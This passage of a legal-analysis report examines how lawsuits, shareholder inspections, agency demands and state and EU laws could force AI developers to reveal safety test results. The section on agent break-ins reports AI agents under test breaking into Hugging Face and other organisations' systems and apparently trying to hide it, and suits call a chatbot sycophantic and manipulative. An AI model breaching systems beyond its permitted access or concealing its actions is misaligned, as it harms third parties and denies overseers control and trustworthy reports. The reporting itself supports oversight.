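|---|---|---|
| AI in legal proceedings | 217 | A plaintiff files a response that she wrote with AI |
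| Intellectual property | 135 | Music publishers sue Anthropic over song lyrics in its training data |
| Consumer protection | 86 | The Federal Trade Commission sues a firm over false claims about its use of AI |
| Data protection | 43 | A user says the dating app Bumble scanned his face without consent |
| Harmful conduct | 38 | Passengers sue Uber over sexual assaults |
| Justice and equity | 22 | A job applicant says Workday's hiring software is biased against people over 40 |
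| Anti-competition | 18 | Plaintiffs accuse Meta of using AI to strengthen a monopoly |

These counts are more reliable than the researchers' percentages, because the percentages use different totals. In the text, the 217 opinions about legal proceedings make up 39% of 559. In a summary table, the same category makes up 27%, which would fit 127 opinions out of 469, so somebody may have swapped two digits. The other six counts are the same in both versions and add up to 342.

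In a typical opinion from the largest category, a judge scolds someone for filing papers that a chatbot wrote, and the lawsuit itself is usually not about AI. In the 135 intellectual property opinions, a plaintiff might get a company's training data or source code in discovery, but would have little reason to ask for its safety tests. In 57 of those opinions, one owner of an AI system was suing another.

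Yu and Hutson think plaintiffs often sue over how a company collected its data or advertised its product, even if they object to something else, because the law on those subjects is clearer or sets a fixed sum for each violation. This would affect which company files the lawsuits reveal. For example, someone worried about facial recognition in general might sue under an Illinois law on biometric data and get records about consent forms.

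The 38 opinions on harmful conduct are the closest to the resident's problem. In the Uber litigation, the plaintiffs alleged that the company's own software had rated a ride as a high risk for sexual assault, and that the company neither changed the driver nor warned the passenger. The resident is looking for a similar warning about her water utility, but the passengers could sue because the assaults had already happened. Fewer than 38 of the opinions concern physical danger, since the category also includes a company's complaint that a client used its AI service without paying.

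No opinion fell under Calo's heading of safety and certification, and the researchers dropped it, adding that courts are not equipped to certify AI systems as safe. The absence is less informative than it seems, partly because the heading was largely about official approval of AI systems. Developers in the United States don't need approval to release a chatbot, so there was little to litigate. GPT-5 also could not choose the heading after the researchers dropped it, so if a customer had sued a developer for skipping a safety test, the model would probably have classified the opinion under consumer protection or harmful conduct.

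### Incidents with no counterpart in court

The team then compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, mostly from the news, about harms and near harms involving AI. They used a copy from 16 March 2026. Their percentages imply that it contained about 988 incidents. The incidents already had labels from a list of AI risks that MIT researchers maintain, and one person matched those labels to the seven kinds of dispute.

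| Kind of incident | Incidents | Closest kind of dispute | Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 | None | None |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 193 | Parts of three categories | Not comparable |
| Discrimination and unequal performance across groups | 147 | Justice and equity | 22 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 84 | None | None |
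| Privacy and security | 76 | Data protection | 43 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 2 | Intellectual property | 135 |

Discrimination makes up about 15% of the incidents but only 6% of the 342 opinions that do not concern legal proceedings. Yu and Hutson suggest that plaintiffs struggle to prove that discrimination by an opaque program was intentional, as some legal claims require, and that the harm is often too scattered for a class action. Another possible reason is that applicants rarely learn that software rejected them.

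The 261 failures have no counterpart in court partly because the two lists categorize incidents differently, so the gap is weaker evidence that the law ignores dangerous AI than it first appears. The MIT label covers ordinary malfunctions as well as alarming behaviour, so it could include a crash by a car that was steering itself, and people do sue over such crashes. In 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million after a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system. A judge in such a case might call the system "driver assistance" and never mention artificial intelligence, and the search would then miss the opinion.

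The researchers explain the gap with reasoning similar to the argument about discovery. Citing Adar and Perry, they write that the law requires an injury, so risks and near misses that have not yet harmed an identifiable plaintiff are "unlikely to be litigated". They conclude that courts mostly react to harm and are badly placed to prevent it.

This agrees with the rulings, but the counts do not test it. The researchers did not separate incidents that injured someone from near misses, which the database also includes. A test would follow both groups for several years and count how many incidents in each led to a lawsuit. If people sued over 20 of every 100 incidents that injured someone but only one of every 100 near misses, it would be hard to explain the difference by anything except the lack of a victim.

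Several other explanations are possible. The database covers the whole world, while the opinions are all American. News editors like stories about strange AI failures, but a software contract dispute may produce three opinions and no news story. The researchers also point out that generative AI may be too recent for many cases to have reached a written federal ruling. Excluding opinions on legal proceedings, only 44 concerned generative AI, and 25 of those date from 2025.

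Judges end some suits for reasons unrelated to injury. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks and relatives of victims said that Facebook's algorithms had recommended the group's content to people who might act on it. A federal appeals court held that the claims were barred by Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, so it did not have to decide whether the algorithms had contributed to the attacks. A chatbot writes its own text, so its developer would have a weaker argument for this protection, though the question is unsettled.

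Written federal opinions cover only a small part of litigation. A lawsuit that settles early or goes to arbitration may produce no opinion, while a long one can produce several, so the count of 559 opinions is not a count of lawsuits. The collection also leaves out state cases, a serious gap because most of the suits over deaths linked to ChatGPT are in California's state courts.

### Suits after chatbot deaths

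*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven kinds of harm that a person's bond with a chatbot might cause, including weaker friendships, deception, loss of autonomy and death. The account is largely speculative, as the paper acknowledges. Bereaved families have filed many of the best-known suits, but someone whose friendships had slowly withered would have great difficulty finding a lawyer, let alone reaching discovery.

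Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024, at age 14. He had spent months talking to a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. That October, Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in a Florida federal court.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed Garcia's claim that the defendants had inflicted emotional distress on purpose, but let most of the others continue, including negligence, product liability, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, but Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that they were speech. She also accepted that the app could count as a product where Garcia objected to its design and not to the ideas it expressed.

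Garcia's complaint relied partly on public information, including press reports that Google had thought the founders' earlier chatbot too risky to release. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, without disclosing the terms. The settlement avoided a trial planned for that November, which would most likely have made internal documents public. The case is the clearest example of an AI injury that met every threshold requirement, but the public learned little from it about what the company had known.

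After Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, his parents found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. They sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August, accusing it of designing a defective product, failing to warn them and putting profit ahead of safety. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company said his death was due at least partly to his misuse of the chatbot, and that its terms forbid users to ask for advice on suicide. Terms of use can therefore help a developer even in a case that stays in court.

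OpenAI also said the family had quoted his conversations selectively, and it gave the court fuller logs under seal. After the suit, OpenAI changed ChatGPT so that it would no longer discuss suicide with users under 18.

Later in 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had loosened ChatGPT's rules on conversations about self-harm. They cited the company's own published guidelines. It is unclear from public reports whether a judge has since ruled on any of their claims, whether they have obtained internal documents, or how the case stood in December 2026.

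In the suits over the deaths of Suzanne Adams and her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, some of the evidence was online from the start because Soelberg had posted videos of himself scrolling through his conversations with ChatGPT. Adams's estate complained that OpenAI would not give it the full logs. Judge Seeborg let the federal suit over Soelberg's death continue alongside the state suit over his mother's. According to Legal Newsline, he reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged harm to other people is a different question from whether it encouraged self-harm. He did not rule on the merits of either claim.

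Two more couples sued OpenAI in October 2026. One sued over the death of their daughter, who had epilepsy. *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Field, 2026) reports that they allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that kept her alive. The other couple, who are Lebanese, sued over the death of their 15-year-old son, Mathias Habib. They want damages and limits on children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party has verified that it is safe, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

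*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists the Habib suit as one of four that the group Tech Justice Law filed on 14 October, after a dozen earlier ones. California has put many of these cases, and the Adams suit, into one coordinated proceeding. A single judge usually supervises discovery for all the cases in such a proceeding, so the families' lawyers can share the cost of reading OpenAI's documents.

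### Whether the death suits reach wider hazards

These families mostly want details specific to their loss, such as what the chatbot said, what the company's monitoring software flagged and who saw the flag. Two of the subjects they ask about overlap with larger dangers.

Several lawsuits concern how OpenAI tested and released GPT-4o, the model that Adam Raine used. Seven suits from November 2025 allege that the company released it too early, despite internal warnings. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) quotes the lawyers' description of the model as "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". The Raines allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week. In 2024, OpenAI employees told the *Washington Post* much the same about the tests meant to prevent catastrophic harm.

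A judge would probably not let the Raines read the results of a test on biological weapons, because that test had nothing to do with their son's death. But emails about who decided to shorten the testing, and why, would be relevant to a claim that OpenAI put profit before safety, and that decision could have affected every test. A suit over one death could therefore show how carefully a company checks for much larger dangers, without revealing what those checks found.

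A second question is when a developer should call the police. Victims and families are suing OpenAI in federal court in California over one of the deadliest mass shootings in Canadian history. After the attack, the company acknowledged that it had banned the shooter's account in 2025 but had not alerted the police at the time.

California's highest court held in 1976 that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI asked the court hearing those suits not to hold it to the standard for therapists. If the judge denies that request, the plaintiffs could ask how OpenAI's staff decide which threats to report. The answer would matter to anyone who fears that a user will plan an attack on a water utility.

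Lawsuits on either subject would not reveal the resident's report, because it describes what a model could do in a test, and no plaintiff in these cases was hurt by that ability.

### Break-ins by AI agents under test

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that act on their own to complete a task) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had not meant them to reach the internet. For everyone except Hugging Face, this was a near miss, an event that does little harm but shows that much greater harm was possible.

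Hugging Face was in a far better legal position than the resident because someone had entered its computers without permission, an injury any court would recognise. Federal and California statutes both let a computer's owner sue over unauthorised access if it causes enough loss. But Hugging Face would have had to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly or intentionally, and OpenAI could have replied that nobody there wanted the agents to attack anyone.

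A 2025 California law prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. That would help Hugging Face, but the company would still have to show what OpenAI's staff knew, and much of the evidence would be in OpenAI's files.

Hugging Face did not sue. According to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight, and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power as compensation. A company in that position has good reason to prefer a private deal, since it may need to work with OpenAI again, but such a deal involves no discovery.

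The first lawsuit came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that the agents had not attacked. LASST sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff sue over conduct that breaks another statute. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's computer access law with "actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST wants an injunction against access that breaks that law and against unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public.

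LASST's own injury is that it had to spend time explaining the incident to regulators and the public instead of doing its usual work. Like the four nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November, it will probably rely on California's 2023 Aetna ruling. But explaining AI risks is close to what LASST normally does. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", and public reports do not make clear whether a judge has ruled on it.

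If the suit survives, it would come closer to the resident's aim than any of the death suits. LASST alleges that OpenAI caused the break-in partly by switching off its agents' cyber safeguards for the test, so records of that decision would be directly relevant to its claim. LASST could then ask directly about the danger that a developer may lose control of its agents, instead of approaching it through a different kind of injury.

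The basic facts were public before anyone sued. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents had probably done it. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* attributes the figure of 700 agents, and the finding that they tried to hide what they had done, to reports by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. LASST used an outside evaluation in its complaint, so the lawsuit drew on the disclosures rather than producing them.

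Other incidents came out in a similar way. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed those breaches itself. OpenAI has also reviewed cases in which its agents tried to reach outside systems, including US government websites, and government inquiries have followed. Public reports do not make clear whether any affected organisation has sued, or lost enough to make a suit worthwhile.

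This is good evidence against the strongest version of the discovery argument, that the public learns of a danger only when a plaintiff forces a company to reveal it. It is weaker evidence about the resident's report. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, so OpenAI could not have kept the break-in secret for long. But when a model does something alarming in a test and never reaches anyone else's computer, no outsider has anything to disclose. METR and Redwood presumably also depended on what OpenAI chose to give them, whereas a plaintiff in discovery can ask a judge to order the company to hand over the rest.

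Several plaintiffs have added the break-ins to suits about other things. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* relays an Associated Press report that the four nonprofits accuse the companies of interfering with people's use of their property, including computer systems. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October mainly allege that it told parents and other users its products were safe when they were not, but they also cite what the company has admitted about Hugging Face.

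The plaintiffs' claims are mostly about chatbots, so OpenAI could object that records about agents are irrelevant. Iowa may have less trouble than the others, because Bernard and Hendrix report that its complaint contains a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. If that count survives, Iowa could demand the records even if the agents never harmed anyone there, since the tests are the subject of the claim.

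## Case histories of files opened without a physical injury

Iowa may get OpenAI's test records without naming an Iowan whom the agents hurt. Other plaintiffs have already obtained AI companies' files in lawsuits over money and broken promises, and government agencies can demand documents without pointing to an injury. So files don't always stay closed until somebody gets hurt. Whether this helps the resident depends on whether the plaintiffs and agencies ask about dangers to the public, and whether she would ever see what they find.

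### A donor sues OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. In August 2024 he sued the company and two of its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, for turning a charity into a business. He also sued Microsoft, its largest backer, for helping them.

A charity's donors cannot always sue over what it does with their money. FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman* (2026) reproduces the order in which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers explained why Musk could sue OpenAI. Until 1964, only California's attorney general could enforce a charitable trust. That year the state's highest court also let people with a "special interest" in a trust sue, and in 2005 an appeals court let a donor sue over UCLA's failure to fill a heart surgery professorship with a qualified person. When OpenAI first challenged Musk's standing, the judge rejected the argument in a footnote. According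 to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, she also held that Musk could sue even though he gave the money through an intermediary.

Musk therefore did not have to show that OpenAI had endangered anybody, or that he needed the money back. His grievance was that OpenAI had used his gift for a purpose he had ruled out, though the two sides disputed whether he had attached those terms. The ruling that sent the main claims to trial came on 15 January 2026, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026).

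By then, discovery had led to the release of thousands of pages of evidence and testimony, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk seeks up to $134B from OpenAI and Microsoft*. In private notes from November 2017, Brockman wrote that he did not want to say the founders were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a business with a stated public purpose.) OpenAI accused Musk's lawyers of picking passages out of context.

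These notes concern money and control. What came out about safety came mostly from witnesses under oath:

- Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her, wrongly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reports that when a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo.
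- Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher, said that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India before the same board had evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she did not think that model was a huge risk, but she wanted the company to set strong precedents before its models became more powerful.
- Two former directors described how little the board knew. Helen Toner said it often learned of important developments from Twitter. Natasha McCauley said, as Piedmont Exedra reports, that the directors doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them.

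The public would want to know about a skipped safety review. But this testimony concerned OpenAI's procedures and did not establish what the skipped reviews would have found. Some of it was also already known. In May 2024, before Musk filed this suit, OpenAI had dissolved one of the safety teams that Campbell discussed. David Schizer, a nonprofit expert hired by Musk's side, said a board should not tolerate a chief executive who skips a review, even if the model turns out to be safe. He was assuming that Musk's lawyers would prove their account.

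Gonzalez Rogers tried to keep the larger questions out, telling the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (WTOP News, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk*, 2026). Musk's lawyers still called the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who listed dangers from discrimination to chatbots that draw users into psychosis. He could have given that list without seeing any OpenAI documents. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces 2023 texts in which Musk used that phrase and Altman agreed with him. The texts reveal something about both men but nothing about any particular model.

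The trial lasted three weeks and ended on 18 May 2026. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that nine advisory jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had missed a three-year deadline. The judge accepted their finding, and Musk said he would appeal. He made his last payment to OpenAI in September 2020, the same month he publicly complained that Microsoft had captured the company. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* notes that the jurors never weighed the merits, so the verdict settled very little about how Altman had run OpenAI.

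The files were opened anyway, because OpenAI had to hand over its documents long before anyone decided that Musk had sued too late. A judge can dismiss a late claim earlier if the complaint itself shows the delay. William Bornmann, the Texas scientist, lost because he sued before anything had happened. Someone who suspects a hidden danger has to avoid suing too early or too late, though courts often extend the deadline for people who could not reasonably have discovered the wrong.

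Few people could bring a suit like Musk's, because most of OpenAI's large rivals began as businesses and have investors instead of donors. Even a suit by Musk's own AI company failed when it relied on trade secrets.

Copyright owners have obtained more data than Musk did. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give newspapers and other plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with users' identities removed. A sample that large might reveal how often people ask for help with a cyberattack, but the plaintiffs wanted to know how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. Confidentiality orders generally stop lawyers from publishing anything else they find.

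### Investors who lost money

An investor who buys shares because a company lied about its safety testing can sue for fraud under federal securities law, even if the product has hurt no one. She must show that the company said something false or misleading that mattered to investors, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, that she relied on it, and that she lost money as a result.

The most encouraging precedent involves Google+, a social network that Google has since closed. In March 2018 Google found that a software fault had exposed private data from as many as 500,000 accounts. It found no sign that anyone had misused the data. Its legal and policy staff warned in a memo that disclosure would attract regulators, and Google did not disclose the fault until the *Wall Street Journal* reported it that October. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell, and investors sued. In 2021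 the Ninth Circuit let their main claims proceed, partly because Alphabet had told investors that its risks had not materially changed. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024, about 47 times the $7.5 million it had paid to settle with the users.

Investors won a large settlement over a near miss, but they learned of the memo from a newspaper, which is the normal order of events. In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), the Supreme Court held that paying too much for a share is not a loss by itself. Suppose a pension fund buys 10,000 shares in an AI developer at $150. If the resident's test report leaks and the price falls to $120, the fund has lost $300,000 and may have a claim. If the report stays in the company's files, it never causes the price to fall, and the fund has nothing to sue over.

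Discovery is also harder to get in these suits, because the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 pauses it during a motion to dismiss. The judge can make exceptions only for specific requests needed to preserve evidence or prevent undue prejudice to a party. The company must keep its relevant records in the meantime, so the evidence should survive the delay. The Act also requires plaintiffs to allege facts that create a "strong inference" of intent or recklessness, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. That is stricter than the plausibility standard that defeated xAI.

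A developer may be safer publishing nothing about its testing than publishing detailed promises, which expose it to more legal claims. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the main securities fraud rule on misleading statements, even if a regulation required the company to speak. An omission violates the rule only if it makes something the company did say misleading.

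A stock market listing would change this. CBS News reported in May 2026 that OpenAI expected to go public later in the year. When a company first sells shares to the public, investors can sue if the offering document contains a serious misstatement or omits a required fact, without proving that the company intended to deceive them. Lawyers preparing that document therefore have a strong reason to ask about alarming test results. But they would be asking on behalf of investors, and an attack on a water utility matters to investors mainly if it lowers the share price.

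### Shareholders who ask to see the books

In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can inspect a company's books and records without suing over a loss. They need a proper purpose, and investigating mismanagement is one. In 2006 the state's highest court refused a shareholder named Seinfeld who suspected that Verizon had overpaid its executives, because he lacked a "credible basis" for the suspicion. The court called this standard the lowest possible burden of proof, and it is much easier to meet than the standard for a lawsuit.

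Shareholders have used their right to inspect company records to investigate physical danger. In 2015 contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. A shareholder obtained minutes showing that the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing the subject. In 2019 Delaware's highest court let him sue the directors on behalf of the company. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, shareholders obtained more than 630,000 pages of records. In 2021 a judge relied on those records in letting a similar suit proceed, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it.

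The law does not require a death, but in both cases deaths gave the shareholders their reason to inspect the files. A leaked report that a board ignored warnings could also be a credible basis for inspection, so an investor with the same information as the resident would be in a better position to see the files than she is.

In March 2025, Delaware amended its law to narrow shareholders' right to inspect company records. Most inspections are now limited to a list of formal documents, such as minutes, materials given to the board and its committees, and recent financial statements. Before the change, judges sometimes ordered companies to produce emails. Now a shareholder who wants something outside the list generally has to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the document is essential to her purpose. A judge can be more flexible if the company kept no minutes.

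A shareholder could therefore probably read the test report if staff had presented it to the board, but not if it had stayed with the safety team. Managers might be tempted to leave bad news out of board papers. But directors have a reason to insist on hearing it, because under the Blue Bell ruling they can be liable for having no system that brings serious safety problems to them. The company can require the shareholder to keep the report confidential, so the public would learn about it only if the shareholder sued and the judge did not let the company redact it.

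OpenAI's business arm and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Shareholders can sue directors for failing to do so only if they own at least 2% of the company. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, that is about $17 billion of shares. If OpenAI lists on a stock exchange, $2 million of shares would be enough.

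### Citizen suits

Some laws let private people enforce them. The Clean Water Act, for example, lets a citizen sue a polluter that violates its permit. The citizen must notify the government first, and any fine goes to the US Treasury.

*Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) is the most helpful Supreme Court ruling for people who fear a danger that may not have harmed them. Laidlaw, a waste company with an incinerator in Roebuck, South Carolina, exceeded its permit limit for mercury discharges into the North Tyger River 489 times between 1987 and 1995. The trial judge found no proven damage to the river but fined the company $405,800. The Supreme Court held, seven to two, that environmental groups had standing because some of their members had stopped fishing or swimming there out of reasonable concern about pollution. The plaintiffs had to show an injury to themselves, not to the river.

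*Laidlaw* seems inconsistent with the Court's view in *Clapper* that people cannot create standing by taking precautions. In *Laidlaw*, the *Clapper* majority explained, no one disputed that the company had released the mercury, so the only question was whether people reacted reasonably. The groups that sued knew about the releases because the Clean Water Act requires permit holders to measure their discharges and report the results publicly, so they could count most of the violations before discovery.

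A similar AI law would need to set a legal limit, require publication of the measurements, and let private people sue over violations. If a published test showed that a model had exceeded the limit, a resident who stopped drinking tap water in response might resemble Laidlaw's neighbours. No federal law does this for AI.

AI companies already face citizen suits over their power supplies. *Waiting 26 years ‘for this shoe to drop’* (Phillis, 2026) describes a suit by the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, in a federal court in Mississippi. The suit accuses Musk's AI company of failing to get permits before running dozens of gas turbines near Memphis to power a data centre. The plaintiffs object to pollution near people's homes, so discovery would concern the turbines and not the company's AI models.

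The company replied that citizen suits are unconstitutional because the Constitution leaves enforcing federal law to the president and federal agencies. The Trump administration joined the case on the company's side, adding that shutting off power to AI that supports the Department of War would harm national security. Phillis counted four federal cases raising this kind of challenge in August 2026. In one, the Pacific Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, represents Springfield, Tennessee, which an environmental group accuses of letting too much sewage into a creek. The environmental group had filed 30 other suits under the same Act since 2010.

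Pacific Legal argues that people who enforce the law should answer to voters, and that activists do not. It mainly objects to suits whose fines go to the Treasury, and would leave alone civil rights suits in which victims receive damages. Supporters of citizen suits reply that Congress allowed them because agencies have limited money and the government is sometimes the polluter. The Memphis case strengthens their argument because the government is defending the company. David Adelman, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Phillis that he would once have put the challengers' chances close to zero but now thinks they could win. If they do, parts of any future citizen suit law on AI safety might be unconstitutional.

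If the developer sold its model to a federal agency and lied about the testing, the former employee in the resident's case might be able to sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act and keep part of any money recovered. The Supreme Court held in 2000 that the government's loss is enough to give such a plaintiff standing. A judge would keep the complaint secret at first while the Justice Department investigated, and the department could demand documents as part of that investigation. These suits also face a constitutional challenge. A federal judge in Florida ruled against them in 2024, and the case went to appeal.

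### Demands by government agencies

Agencies have the clearest way around the threshold requirements. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), salt producers refused to report to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on whether they were obeying an earlier order about their pricing. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that an agency can investigate on suspicion that a company is breaking the law, or "just because it wants assurance that it is not". He compared the agency to a grand jury, which "does not depend on a case or controversy" to get evidence.

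The agency's demand must be within its authority, reasonably relevant and not too vague. If a company refuses to comply, the agency asks a federal judge to enforce the demand. The judge applies this lenient test instead of the threshold requirements that the resident must meet.

The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices. By statute, a practice can be unfair if it is "likely to cause" substantial injury to consumers, so the agency can investigate a danger before anyone is hurt. It can also order companies to report on their business for a study, without suspecting them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test chatbots that act as companions for children.

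A year later, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation of AI developers, according to Reuters in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (September 2026). Axios, in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. If so, that disclosure did not prompt the investigation. It is unclear from public reports which documents the agency has demanded.

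The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission similar powers over companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU. The Commission can request documents, and if they are insufficient or it suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate a model itself and ask for access to its source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if they refuse or mislead it. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act's main duties.

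Neither agency has to show the public what it receives. Documents that the FTC compels someone to hand over are exempt from public records requests under federal law, though the agency can share them with Congress and other law enforcement agencies. It can publish studies if it leaves out trade secrets. Its study of partnerships between AI developers and cloud computing companies began in January 2024 and produced a staff report a year later. The Commission also has to protect confidential business information. The resident might first hear of the test report when officials who found it alarming sued the developer or announced a fine, and she might never hear of it if they found it reassuring.

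Officials also have to choose to investigate. A government that wants to protect an AI company, as the federal government does in the Memphis turbine case, may not demand the company's test results. State attorneys general might, because they can usually issue investigative demands under their own states' consumer protection laws.

### State AI safety laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires some disclosure before anything goes wrong. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). The laws differ in what information they make available and to whom.

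| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | The company's safety framework, and a summary of its risk assessments with each new model | The company's safety framework |
| What only officials see | Reports of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and summaries of risks from models used inside the company | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Who can seek penalties | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |
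| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Private parties cannot seek these penalties. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the California law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this. The group could publish its accusation and hope that the attorney general would act. A nonprofit might try to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but the developer would argue that the legislature reserved enforcement for the attorney general.

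The only private people the California law allows to sue are employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if their employer punishes them for reporting a catastrophic danger. The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it would not protect the former employee for telling the resident.

Whether the law covers the resident's report depends on how it defines "catastrophic risk." The risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and it has to come from a listed kind of event, such as expert help with a chemical or biological weapon, or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A test showing that a model could attack a water utility on its own would fit this definition, but a test showing that it could only advise a human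 hacker might not. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models treats help with cyberattacks as a risk that developers should assess, so officials in Brussels might find it easier to demand the same test than officials in Sacramento would.

Companies that publish documents in California can black out trade secrets and details that would endanger the public, but they must keep the complete versions for five years. This partly makes up for the federal discovery rules, which don't require companies to preserve files when nobody expects a lawsuit.

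### The European Union's liability rules

Most EU countries have nothing like American discovery, so a claimant there usually has to rely on her own evidence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive changes this for people hurt by defective products. It replaces a directive from 1985, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product.

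Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity would make either excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. This would be very useful to a person injured by an AI system, who may have no idea how it works.

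The claimant must still have suffered damage. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data. It excludes property and data used only for professional purposes, and only individuals can claim, so a water utility could not use it to recover the cost of replacing its pumps. A resident could ask for the developer's test report if untreated water had made her ill, but not if she only feared falling ill.

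The Court of Justice of the European Union extended the old directive a little further in 2015. Guidant, a company that Boston Scientific later bought, had found that some of its pacemakers might fail, and surgeons replaced them in patients whose own devices nobody had shown to be faulty. The court held that all the pacemakers in the group counted as defective because the potential defect was so dangerous, and that the cost of the operations counted as damage. The reasoning fits AI models, since every copy of a model has the same flaws. But the patients needed surgery to avoid the danger. The resident would have to show a comparable cost of her own, and a judge might not accept the cost of bottled water.

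National parliaments had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A year before that deadline, Germany's cabinet approved a bill to replace the country's Product Liability Act. If a parliament misses the deadline, a claimant generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. Her access to a developer's files may therefore depend for some time on which country she lives in.

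The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have applied to claims based on carelessness, and would have let people ask for evidence about a high-risk AI system before suing if the company had already refused their request for it. This was broader than the US federal rule on testimony before a suit. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year.

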